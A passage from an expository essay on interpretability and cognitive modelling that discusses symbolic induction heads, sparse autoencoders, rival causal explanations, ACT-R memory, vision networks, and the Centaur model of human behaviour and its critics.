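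The complete examples in both texts end with the same tokens, and both texts have the same right answer. If a head passed on only a token's identity, copying its output from the second text to the first should change nothing. But if the head passed on the token's role, the model should apply the ABB rule to "ks, ixe" and answer "ixe", which is wrong for both texts. The test is demanding because the model can't give the predicted answer just by copying the answer to the other text.

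Yang and colleagues measured the effect with *logits*, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Let *d* be the logit for "ixe" minus the logit for "ks". The effect of patching is then

d after patching − d before patching

If *d* rises from −3 to 1, for example, the effect is 4 and the model now prefers "ixe".

For the third stage, the researchers used two texts with the same rule but swapped the tokens in the unfinished example, so the right answers were "ks" and "ixe". The predicted role is A in both texts, so copying a head's output from one text to the other should change the answer only if the head passes on the token itself.

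The results fitted the proposal. Patching in early layers changed the role, mostly at the last token of each complete example, and so did patching in middle layers at the end of the text. Patching in later layers, also at the end of the text, changed the token. Only a small proportion of the heads had these effects, and those heads generally gave most weight to the positions that the proposal predicted.

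Yang and colleagues then ablated the heads of each type, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they ablated the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to do as much damage. They conclude that the heads are both necessary and sufficient for the task. By "sufficient" they mean only that changing the heads' outputs changes the answer in a predictable way. The heads could hardly do the task without the rest of the network.

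It is less clear whether the heads process symbols in a strict sense. The outputs of the first two types of head mainly reflected roles but also contained some information about the specific tokens. However, when Yang and colleagues trained a decoder to identify from these outputs which of the two rules a text followed, it was right more than 98 per cent of the time on texts with entirely new tokens. Some part of the output must therefore represent the rule in the same way whatever the tokens are.

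Yang and colleagues identify parts, what they do and how they are organised, which is more than Sternberg did in his analysis of memory search. But the retrieval heads can find "ks" only if the model has linked it with role A, and they assume that the model does this in a way other researchers had already found. Because they assume this step, their account is still what Machamer, Darden and Craver call a mechanism sketch, though a detailed one.

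Yang and colleagues repeated the patching experiments on 12 more models, all much weaker than today's best. Eight of them were almost always right when given ten examples, and each had all three types of head. The other four, which were versions of GPT-2, did badly, and there was no robust evidence that they had symbol abstraction heads.

Yang and colleagues also found the same three stages in two other tasks, letter-string analogies and word analogies. But the heads that mattered most for word analogies often differed from those that mattered for the other tasks. The tasks therefore share mainly their three-stage organisation, which is the kind of similarity that defenders of functional analysis emphasise.

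### The same rule in other networks

Wessel's later study, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, examined when these stages appear by varying the number of examples in the text given to three families of models. The stages were working before the models became accurate, and the effect of individual heads grew by up to eight times between one example and ten. Copying in activations from texts with more examples raised accuracy from 17 to 88 per cent on texts with one example, and from 1 to 56 per cent on texts with none.

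Wessel also inserted *function vectors*, which are activations that represent the task the examples demonstrate. When the model was given no examples, these vectors raised accuracy to as much as 86 per cent, but only if the retrieval stage was intact. They could largely replace the induction stage, as one would expect if the retrieval stage uses the induction stage's output.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (November 2026), Li and Webb trained small networks on the task from scratch. They used the design of GPT-2 Small and gave each network one complete example and one unfinished one. Three heads in the first layer were symbol abstraction heads, but there were no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. The network stored the two tokens of the unfinished example separately, then rotated its activations according to the rule so that the right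 token ended up where the output layer would read it.

These small networks therefore produce the same behaviour as Llama by a partly different mechanism. Li and Webb suspect that a network needs more varied rules, and more uncertainty about which rule applies, to develop the other two types of head, but have not tested this.

They also developed a way to measure how far a network relies on abstract roles. They averaged the activations at the last token of the complete example, once over ABA texts and once over ABB texts. In an ABA text, they then replaced the activation at that token, *z*, with

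z − (ABA average) + (ABB average)

The *flip rate* is the proportion of texts in which the network then gives the answer that the opposite rule requires. It depended heavily on how varied the training data were:

| Number of different tokens in training | Number of rules | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

Li and Webb took these measurements when the networks first reached 95 per cent accuracy. A network trained on 100 tokens and two rules could therefore do the task well without using abstract roles in this way. If training continued long after that point, the flip rate rose sharply.

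A behavioural test could also expose the difference. In some training sets, Li and Webb restricted certain tokens to role A and others to role B, then swapped these roles in the test. When all the tokens had fixed roles, networks trained on 100 tokens failed the test, while those trained on larger vocabularies passed. This supports Williams and colleagues' view of behavioural evidence, because an experiment designed to separate the possibilities showed how a network was doing the task when accuracy on familiar texts did not.

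Li and Webb even obtained a flip rate of 100 per cent in a network with no attention heads. They conclude that symbolic mechanisms develop mainly because of the variety of the training data, not the design of the network. The evidence is good for the two simple tasks they studied, but in the network without attention it shows only that some internal state represents the role and affects the answer. Li and Webb say they don't yet know how this network implements the process, so they have found a component of its mechanism but not the rest.

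### Sparse autoencoders and feature splitting

Attention heads are convenient parts because engineers built them into the network. But the boundaries that engineers drew may not be the ones that matter. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and many researchers think that networks represent *features*, such as "vertical edge" or "the Golden Gate Bridge", by patterns of activity across many neurons. ("Feature" sometimes means the pattern and sometimes what it represents, which is the distinction between vehicle and content.)

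A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to find such patterns. It receives a list of activations, *x*, describes it as a mixture of features from a large dictionary, and reconstructs the activations from that description. Suppose that *f*ᵢ, which is never negative, is the amount of feature *i* in the mixture and that x̂ is the reconstruction. In a standard version, training minimises

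‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that tends to make the autoencoder use few features at a time. The researcher sets the penalty's strength, λ.

Suppose that two neurons have activations of 0.6 and 0.8. If the dictionary has one feature for each neuron, the description is 0.6 of the first and 0.8 of the second, which adds up to 1.4. If the dictionary also has a third feature for this combination, the autoencoder can describe the same activity as one unit of that feature, for a total of 1. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. If the combination is common, an autoencoder with three features will probably learn a feature for it, while one with only two may not.

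The features that researchers find therefore depend partly on how many they allow. With a larger dictionary, a feature for bridges in general might split into separate features for different bridges. Researchers call this *feature splitting*, and Williams and colleagues report that researchers have no principled basis for choosing between the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also lists among the method's problems duplicated features and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random starting point.

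### Rival explanations that pass the same tests

A broad feature and several narrow ones can both be correct, since they can describe the same thing at different levels of detail. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for explanations that conflict. They fixed the behaviour to be explained and the type of explanation, and asked whether the field's usual tests would then rule out all but one.

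Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true or only the second is. Because the networks were so small, the researchers could list all the candidate explanations and test each one.

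Some researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one algorithm could achieve perfect interchange intervention accuracy in the same network, and that the same algorithm could fit several groups of neurons equally well. Others start by looking for a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues also found that several circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

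The adding example shows how this can happen. Suppose that three neurons simply hold *a*, *b* and *c*, and that an output neuron adds all three in one step. We can treat the first two neurons together as standing for *a* + *b*. If we copy both from the source (4, 5, 10) into the base (1, 2, 3), the output is

4 + 5 + 3 = 12

which is what the algorithm that adds *a* and *b* first predicts. But we can also treat the last two neurons as standing for *b* + *c*. Copying those gives

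1 + 5 + 10 = 16

which is what the algorithm that adds *b* and *c* first predicts. Both accounts will pass for every possible pair of inputs, although the network takes neither of these intermediate steps.

In this example, the neurons hold only *a* and *b*, and our mapping adds them together. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove much more generally that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched with any algorithm if researchers may use mappings of any complexity. Passing the test then reveals nothing about the network. This resembles the warming rock that "computes" once somebody labels its temperatures suitably, except that here the match must also survive interventions.

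Researchers usually avoid this result by allowing only *linear* mappings, which can add activations and multiply them by constants. They justify this with the hypothesis that networks encode features linearly. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear mappings, and if the hypothesis is false, they may miss variables that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because, without the restriction, nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match. The restriction also doesn't guarantee a single answer, since both mappings in the adding example are linear.

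Patching is still useful despite these results. Yang and colleagues copied the outputs of whole heads and made a definite prediction about the answer, so their results could owe little to the choice of mapping. It is hard to know how common such conflicts are in large networks. A language model has many more behaviours than a network that computes XOR, which gives researchers more chances to tell two explanations apart, but it also has many more groups of neurons that might fit an explanation by chance.

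### True features or useful ones

Williams and colleagues question an assumption often implicit in interpretability research, that each network has one correct set of features and that feature splitting is a failure to find it. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Biologists, similarly, don't regard cells as more real than organs. One broad feature may be more useful for stopping a model from mentioning bridges, but correcting a mistake about a particular bridge may require a narrower one.

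*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues instead that a network's own computations are a unique underlying explanation of what it does. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. In the adding example, this standard seems to favour the plain account on which the network adds three numbers at once, because no neuron ever holds *a* + *b* or *b* + *c*.

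Pluralism is a good response to feature splitting, where the rival descriptions differ in their level of detail, but it is less satisfying as a response to Méloux and colleagues, who held both the purpose and the level of detail constant. Pluralists could say that we need not choose between explanations that are equally good for predicting and controlling the network, an option Méloux and colleagues mention. However, "it adds *a* and *b* first" and "it adds *b* and *c* first" are claims about what happens in the network, and they can't both be the whole truth about how it reaches a single answer. Franklin-Hall's similar objection about quarter-neurons was that an account can be causal and useful without dividing the system into the right parts.

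Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a rule for choosing. They measure an explanation by the amount of information needed to describe the network's behaviour with its help:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

The first term measures the explanation's complexity, and the second measures how unfaithful it is. Because researchers already know exactly what the network computes, Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on error and choose the shortest explanation within it, rather than simply minimising the total. The limit applies to each component as well as to the final output, so an explanation can't qualify just by predicting the output correctly.

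Suppose three explanations of a network are 50, 200 and 5,000 words long, and their errors are 30, 4 and 0 per cent respectively. If we want the shortest explanation with an error of at most 5 per cent, we should choose the 200-word one. If we lower the limit to 1 per cent, we should choose the 5,000-word one.

Gauderis and colleagues also suggest rewriting a network in simpler parts without changing what it does. In their example, a network classifies animals by both species and colour. The two processes seem mixed together at first, but dividing the network differently separates them, so that each can be explained briefly.

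The rule works for the adding example because "it adds all three numbers" is completely accurate and shorter than either two-step account. But if the two-step accounts were the only candidates, the rule couldn't choose between them, because they are equally long. Brevity is also an imperfect guide to understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who also connect explanation with compression, point out that a compressed computer file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original. Researchers still have to decide how much error to tolerate, in which components and on which inputs. The proposal therefore allows considerable pluralism, but it requires researchers to state their choices so that others can compare the results.

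### From word statistics to principles

How to divide a network also matters to the question of whether language models understand anything. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model contains mechanisms of many kinds, and that one should ask which of them is responsible for a particular task. At the bottom of their hierarchy are mechanisms that involve no understanding, such as reciting memorised text or relying on how often words occur together. Above these they place three varieties of understanding:

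- *Conceptual understanding* requires a feature that connects the different ways in which one thing can appear, such as descriptions of the same bridge in many languages.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* requires connections between features that correspond to facts, such as the fact that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and the ability to keep track of changes.
- *Principled understanding* requires a compact circuit that captures the rule behind many facts, so that the model no longer needs to memorise them one by one.

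Their main example of the first kind comes from Adly Templeton and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to find a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's 2024 language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to text about it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only when the input contained the bridge. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model steered every conversation to the bridge, and it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge when asked about its physical form.

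This is good evidence that the feature can affect what the model writes. But the feature was set to ten times its normal maximum, and Craver, Glennan and Povich's matching condition was meant to exclude stimulation so far outside the usual range. Switching the feature off, or patching in values from ordinary texts, would better test what it normally does.

One piece of evidence for principled understanding is *grokking*, in which a network does well only on the examples it has memorised for a long time, then quite suddenly begins to solve new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as one would expect if a short rule had replaced a long list of examples. Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies showed a related pattern, although the method these networks used first already worked on new texts of the familiar kind.

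Beckmann and Queloz rely on the view that understanding consists in grasping how things are connected. Someone who thinks it also requires conscious experience, or contact with the world beyond text, could accept every finding about circuits and still reject the conclusion. The hierarchy is useful even to such a critic, because it distinguishes more reliable ways of producing an answer from less reliable ones. Beckmann and Queloz stress that higher mechanisms don't replace lower ones, so a single model may use a general procedure for some sums and memorised answers for others, and we can't tell which it used from a correct answer alone.

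## Artificial systems as models of human cognition

A correct answer also doesn't show whether a system found it in the way a person would. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but by such different means that jet engines reveal little about wings. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use this old comparison to distinguish two kinds of model. A *functional* model reproduces only what a natural system does, while a *structural* model also does it by similar internal means. (A functional model in this sense may not even match the simpler operations that a functional analysis describes.)

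Programs can match human cognition more or less closely. Computers aren't made of neurons, so a program can share a mechanism with people only if the mechanism is described without specifying what its parts are made of. Da Pelo and colleagues cite the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who warned against placing too few or too many restrictions on a model. If we place none, any computer that behaves correctly will do, and if we apply every possible restriction, we end up reproducing a whole human being. Researchers therefore have to decide which details a model must share with people.

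### Memory in a cognitive architecture

A *cognitive architecture* is a computer model of the parts of the mind that stay the same from task to task, such as its memory and its way of choosing actions. Its designers decide what every part does, so it is easier than with a trained network to say what in the model would have to match human cognition. The psychologist John Anderson and colleagues developed ACT-R, one of the best-known architectures, which chooses its actions with if–then rules. A rule can request a fact, such as "3 + 4 = 7", from *declarative memory*, and the fact then appears in a *buffer*, a small store that the rules can read.

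Every fact has an *activation*, which depends partly on how often and how recently the system has used it. If it used the fact t₁, t₂, …, tₙ seconds ago, this part of the activation is usually

B = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + … + tₙ^−0.5)

When several facts fit a request, ACT-R retrieves the most active one. If none is active enough, retrieval fails. Leaving aside the other influences on activation, the retrieval time is

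F × e^(−B)

where F is a constant. Suppose that F is 0.2 seconds. If ACT-R used a fact only once, 100 seconds ago, the sum inside the logarithm is 0.1, and retrieval takes 0.2/0.1 = 2 seconds. If ACT-R also used it 25 seconds ago, the sum is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and retrieval takes about 0.67 seconds. The same equation therefore covers both practice and forgetting.

Language agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, often have a memory too. In a simple version, the agent saves notes in a database and later searches for those most similar to its current question. This serves the same purpose as ACT-R's declarative memory. To show how such systems can still differ, Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, describe every mechanism by seven fields. For ACT-R and a simple searchable store, the fields look roughly like this:

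| Field | ACT-R's declarative memory | A simple searchable store |
|---|---|---|
| State: what the mechanism works on | Facts with activations, and buffers | Notes and a search index |
| Control: what chooses the next step | Rules that compete on expected usefulness | The language model or the program around it |
| Trigger: what starts a retrieval | A rule requests a fact | The agent runs a search |
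| Persistence: what lasts | Facts stay but become harder to retrieve | Notes stay equally easy to find until someone deletes them |
| Failure: what can go wrong | No matching fact is active enough | The search finds nothing, or the wrong note |
| Learning: what changes later behaviour | Each use makes a fact easier to retrieve | New notes add information, but searching changes nothing |
| Resources: what limits it | Retrieval takes time, which depends on activation | Storage space and how much text the model can read |

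Some agents come closer to ACT-R than this. Fan and Lan grade modern systems on how fully they carry out an older mechanism. The lowest of their five grades is for systems that merely resemble the mechanism, and the highest is for systems whose experience changes how they make later decisions. They give the highest grade to AgeMem, a memory system for agents, but they haven't yet checked whether independent judges would assign the same grades.

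An agent that matched ACT-R in all seven fields would share a mechanism with ACT-R, but it would share one with people only if ACT-R is right about people. Experiments can at least contradict ACT-R. In 1974 Anderson reported that people who had memorised sentences placing characters in locations took longer to recognise a sentence if they had learned more facts about its character or location. ACT-R explains this by having each concept spread a limited amount of activation over the facts that involve it, so each fact receives less when there are more. The simple store would not produce the delay. A different theory of memory might also explain it, so the result supports ACT-R's account but does not establish it.

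### Networks and the visual system

Nobody decides in advance what the parts of a trained network will do, so researchers have to look for a correspondence afterwards. An influential attempt began in 2014, when Daniel Yamins and colleagues studied a many-layered network that had learned to recognise objects in photographs. In the brains of people and monkeys, visual signals pass from the primary visual cortex (V1) through several areas, including V4, to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). The network's lower layers best predicted the activity of neurons in V1, its middle layers those in V4, and its higher layers those in IT. The match was striking because the network had learned to label photographs, not to imitate neurons.

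Rosa Cao and Yamins argued in 2024 that such a network can be an abstract mechanistic model of vision. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, explain their proposal, "3M++", as a revision of Kaplan and Craver's 3M requirement that allows a less direct correspondence between model and brain. It sets two conditions:

- *Runnable abstraction:* the model takes the same kind of input as the brain, performs the task, and predicts the pattern of behaviour, including errors.
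- *Transform similarity:* one can map the model's internal states onto the brain's by the same kind of transformation that relates one individual's brain to another's.

The second condition is clever because even two monkeys have no exactly matching neurons. To compare them, researchers might predict the response of each neuron in one monkey from a weighted sum of the responses of many neurons in the other. If such a mapping is enough to show that two monkeys see in the same way, it would be unfair to demand a closer match from a network.

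Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023) that good predictions don't show which features a network uses. Features occur together in ordinary photographs. Cats have both a cat's outline and fur, so a network that recognises fur could predict the activity of neurons that respond to outlines. Researchers have to separate the two features to find out which one the network uses. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had done this with pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, which people usually identified as a cat but standard networks usually classified as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues argued that the networks accounted for almost none of the findings from psychological experiments, which are designed to separate possible causes in this way.

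This particular difference has since narrowed. In 2023 Google researchers reported that a much larger network, ViT-22B, chose the outline in 87 per cent of such conflicts, compared with 96 per cent for people and 20 to 30 per cent for most earlier networks. But Colin Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared more than 200 networks and found that very different designs predicted activity in the human visual cortex about equally well. The networks' training images affected the predictions more than their designs did. This supports Bowers and colleagues, since we can't use equally good predictions to determine which design the brain resembles.

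One could instead conclude that the designs differ only in unimportant details. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, note that different architectures can arrive at similar representations, which they regard as good hypotheses about the brain. This is a reasonable way to find hypotheses, but networks that learned from similar photographs could also share shortcuts. Experiments like Geirhos's are still needed to distinguish shared shortcuts from representations that the brain might also use.

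### Centaur

The dispute about prediction has since moved from vision to cognition as a whole. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychological experiments. They first wrote out as text the data from 160 experiments on memory, learning, decision-making and other topics, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose. The resulting collection, Psych-101, covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices.

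They then trained Llama-3.1 70B on data from 90 per cent of the participants. They kept its original weights fixed and added new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. Only the participants' choices counted in training, so Centaur learned to predict what people would do rather than the text of the instructions.

To score a model, Binz and colleagues used the *negative log-likelihood*. If the model gave a probability of *p* to the choice that a person actually made, its score for that choice is

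−ln p

and a lower average is better. A model that gave every actual choice a probability of 64 per cent would score about 0.44, which was Centaur's average for the remaining participants. Centaur did better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments for which Binz and colleagues had such models. They also tested it on experiments that were not in the training data:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
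|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The new tests differ in how far they go beyond the training data. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the structure of the task. Psych-101 included gambling tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Logical reasoning was the most distant test, because Binz and colleagues had deliberately excluded it from the training data. Centaur did better than Llama on this test, but its score corresponds to a probability of only about 19 per cent for each answer that participants gave.

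Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. They also report that its internal states predict human brain activity better than Llama's do. Da Pelo and colleagues answer that this is only a correlation, which could arise because people and the model encounter the same tasks.

### What the critics tested

Critics have asked whether Centaur does the experimental tasks at all. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. It still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four, and did so again when they replaced the instructions with one to always choose "J". When they left only the sequence of earlier choices, it still outperformed the specialised models on two of the four.

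The last result is the most revealing. People tend to repeat their choices or alternate between them, so earlier choices contain clues to the next one, and Centaur can evidently use these clues without knowing what the choices were about. Removing only the instructions is weaker evidence, since the rest of the text still described the options and the points that people won. Centaur did best with the original instructions, so it does use some of the other information. But a person told always to choose "J" would presumably do so, and Centaur did not predict this.

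Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, raised a different problem. Binz and colleagues had mostly asked Centaur to predict each choice from the person's real earlier choices. Suppose someone chooses slot machine 1 for 55 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and chooses machine 2 for the next 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be wrong only once in 99 predictions, but it will never switch machines when it plays by itself.

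Namazova and colleagues therefore let Centaur play by itself. In one game, machine 1 paid out 80 per cent of the time and machine 2 paid out 20 per cent, and these chances swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur adapted weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all, whereas the original Llama came closer to the expected pattern. This comparison was with a simple mathematical model of learning, not with real people. Centaur did differ from people in a second gambling task, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left, and it made more errors than people in a card-sorting task with hidden rules.

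Binz and colleagues had already simulated the second gambling task, and Centaur earned about as many points as people did (54.1 on average, against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed with the number of rounds left. A model can earn a human-like score without changing strategy when people would. The pattern of choices is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the score, because the experimenters designed the task to reveal that pattern.

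*Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition, and so behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur proposes no cognitive mechanisms and could probably model any data with enough statistical regularity. However, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted 64 per cent of people's moves in economic games but only 35 per cent of an artificial player's. This shows that its training made it specific to people, though the same method might have produced an equally good model of the artificial player.

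Da Pelo and colleagues tried to match Centaur without training a model on human data. They gave ordinary language models a description of the rewards in the spaceship task, which the models could look up before choosing. The best model scored about 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). However, when the researchers withheld the rewards for the current round, the scores of the two models they retested rose to 0.67 and 0.69, close to the 0.69 that tossing a coin would give. People learn the reward only after they choose, so the first comparison was uneven. Da Pelo and colleagues also had to estimate the models' choice probabilities by asking each question 150 times. Their broader point, that matching behaviour doesn't establish a matching mechanism, doesn't depend on this experiment.

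### From a prediction to an explanation

Despite these criticisms, Centaur can still help psychologists find mechanisms. Binz and colleagues included a case study of this, in which people had to choose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, was given the data and generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating to break ties. This rule fitted the choices better than the strategies in the original study, but not as well as Centaur did.

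The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In all of them, people had preferred a product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the new model fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did. This small model provides the explanation, since it describes steps that people might go through. Centaur helped by showing that the strict rule had left some predictable choices unexplained.

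Researchers can also look for mechanisms inside the network. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, sorted the features of a small language model into 270 groups. Changing the activity of a group usually changed the output as expected from its supposed function. The groups also helped predict activity in the human cortex during language comprehension, and the researchers used them to identify possible improvements to existing models of how people make decisions. Sun and colleagues say that the comparison doesn't imply biological equivalence. The interventions tested what the groups do in the language model, not whether anything in the brain does the same.

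### How language could work and how it does

Suzuki and Sugawara argue that we can learn something about human language from a language model even if it works quite differently from a brain. They compare it with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of counter on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind. The grid became segregated even when each counter needed only about a third of its neighbours to be of its own kind. This undermined the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, although it didn't explain why any real city is segregated.

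Some linguists similarly claim that children need innate knowledge specific to language to learn grammar, because they hear too little language, and too imperfect a sample of it, to learn it otherwise. A network that learned grammar without such knowledge would count against this claim, however it worked internally. According to Suzuki and Sugawara, the network would provide a how-possibly explanation of grammar learning, but not necessarily a how-actually one.

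The evidence so far is mixed. One team found that many models do badly on certain complex constructions and often learn real language patterns less easily than patterns that no human language has. Another found that models' judgements of sentences generally reflect how phrases fit inside other phrases. The amount of training matters too, since children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13 and most large models are trained on thousands of times more. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition, limited models to 100 million words or fewer, and some did about as well as much larger models on grammar tests. But many of the best entries were trained on the same text hundreds of times, which no child does, so they show that the information is in the text but not that a child could extract it.

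For a how-actually explanation, Suzuki and Sugawara apply Cao and Yamins's two conditions. On the first, language models predict some human behaviour well but not enough of it. Psychologists often measure how unexpected a word is by its *surprisal*,

−log P(word | the words before it)

and people do read surprising words more slowly. But in sentences that lead the reader astray, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", people slow down much more than the models' surprisal predicts. This suggests that people have to revise their analysis of the sentence in a way that surprisal doesn't capture.

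The second condition is difficult even to apply. Language models predict brain activity during reading, but untrained models also do so to some extent. A later analysis of the same brain scans found that simple features such as sentence length and word position accounted for much of this success. Neuroscientists also disagree about where the main language areas begin and end, so, unlike for vision, there is no agreed sequence of stages to compare with a model's layers. Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that current models don't yet meet the conditions, and place these models on a scale between the two kinds of explanation.

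Futrell and Mahowald are more optimistic. They reject the argument that because language models learn from strings of words, they can represent only statistics about those strings. They point out that people learn language from sounds, but nobody infers that people can represent only sounds. This is a good reply to the claim that language models couldn't share a mechanism with people, but it doesn't show that they do. Futrell and Mahowald treat the models as sources of hypotheses about the brain, not as replacements for linguistic theory.

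### Three tests of sameness

Researchers have proposed more systematic ways to judge whether two systems work alike. Da Pelo and colleagues use the *Minimal Cognitive Grid*, which Antonio Lieto introduced in 2021. It starts with a psychological theory of the task and lists the mechanisms that the theory requires. Each mechanism gets a weight *w*, with the weights adding up to 1, and a score *s* of 1 if the system has it and 0 if not. The structural score is

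S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

The grid combines S, after a slight adjustment, with scores from 0 to 1 for generality (G) and for how well the system's performance matches people's (M):

plausibility = 0.5 × S + 0.25 × G + 0.25 × M

Da Pelo and colleagues applied this to Centaur's performance in the spaceship task. A player chooses one of two spaceships, each of which flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet 30 per cent of the time. The player then asks an alien there for treasure. Someone who plans ahead combines these chances with the value of each planet. If planet X is worth 0.8 and planet Y 0.2, the spaceship that usually goes to X is worth

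0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

and the other is worth 0.38. According to the theory, people use a mixture of such planning and a simpler habit of repeating whatever paid off. The theory therefore requires a mechanism for planning, one for gradually updating values after each reward, and a memory that keeps information during the round but has a limited capacity. Centaur got credit only for keeping information. Its structural score was 0.17, and its plausibility was

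0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 ≈ 0.42

Da Pelo and colleagues' conclusion that Centaur lacks mechanisms for planning and for updating values seems premature. They ruled out updating because Centaur's weights don't change during the task. But language models can learn the ABA rule from examples without any change in their weights, so Centaur might keep track of values in its activations. Da Pelo and colleagues ruled out planning because of Centaur's design, without looking for a planning mechanism through experiments such as patching.

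The formula also lets a system with none of the required mechanisms score about 0.5, higher than Centaur, just for being general and behaving like people. Da Pelo and colleagues say that these virtues shouldn't compensate for missing mechanisms, but in a weighted sum they do. The structural score alone is more informative than the sum.

Even that score measures agreement with a theory. Psychologists have rival theories of how people understand metaphors, as Donvito and Lieto (2026) acknowledge in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*. According to one, we understand "my job is a jail" by matching relations in one domain with relations in another, while according to the other, we put the job into a category of confining things. Donvito and Lieto test every system against the requirements of both theories. This avoids favouring either, but if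 people use only one of these methods, a system that used both would score higher than a system that used only the human method, despite being less like us.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, propose a procedure in four stages instead of a score. Their example is a reasoning test in which people choose the missing picture in a grid of shapes:

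1. *Adapt the task.* Other researchers turned the pictures into digits so that a language model could read them.
2. *State the link.* Researchers have to say what in the model corresponds to what in people. For example, they might compare the model's answers with people's answers, or the length of its written reasoning with people's response times.
3. *Measure the fit*, especially in the conditions that distinguish one theory from another.
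4. *Compare models* that differ in design or training, or that lack certain components, to find out which features are necessary for the fit.

The second stage matters because a model may fit people under one link and not under another. For instance, a model's written reasoning may misrepresent how it reached its answer, so the length of that reasoning could match people's response times for an irrelevant reason. The fourth stage does the most to connect behaviour with mechanism. If only the tested networks with a certain kind of memory make the same errors as people, this is a reason to look for a similar memory in people. It does not prove that people have one, because an untested kind of network might make the same errors without it.

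The most direct method compares two artificial networks. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks follow the same algorithm without first identifying it. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't contribute to the task, so each variant should still use the original algorithm. They then compare a network's internal states with those of its own variants and those of the other network. If the two networks use the same algorithm, neither the variants nor the other network should be consistently more similar.

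Suppose that we make 20 such comparisons, ten starting from each network. If *k* is the number in which the network's own variant is closer, the *congruity* of the two networks is

1 − |k/10 − 1|

If the variant is closer in all 20, congruity is 0. If it is closer in ten, congruity is 1.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built networks for six algorithms, four that sort the list first and two that rely on counting. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The method also separated two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Other researchers had found that these families use different circuits to work out who receives something in a sentence.

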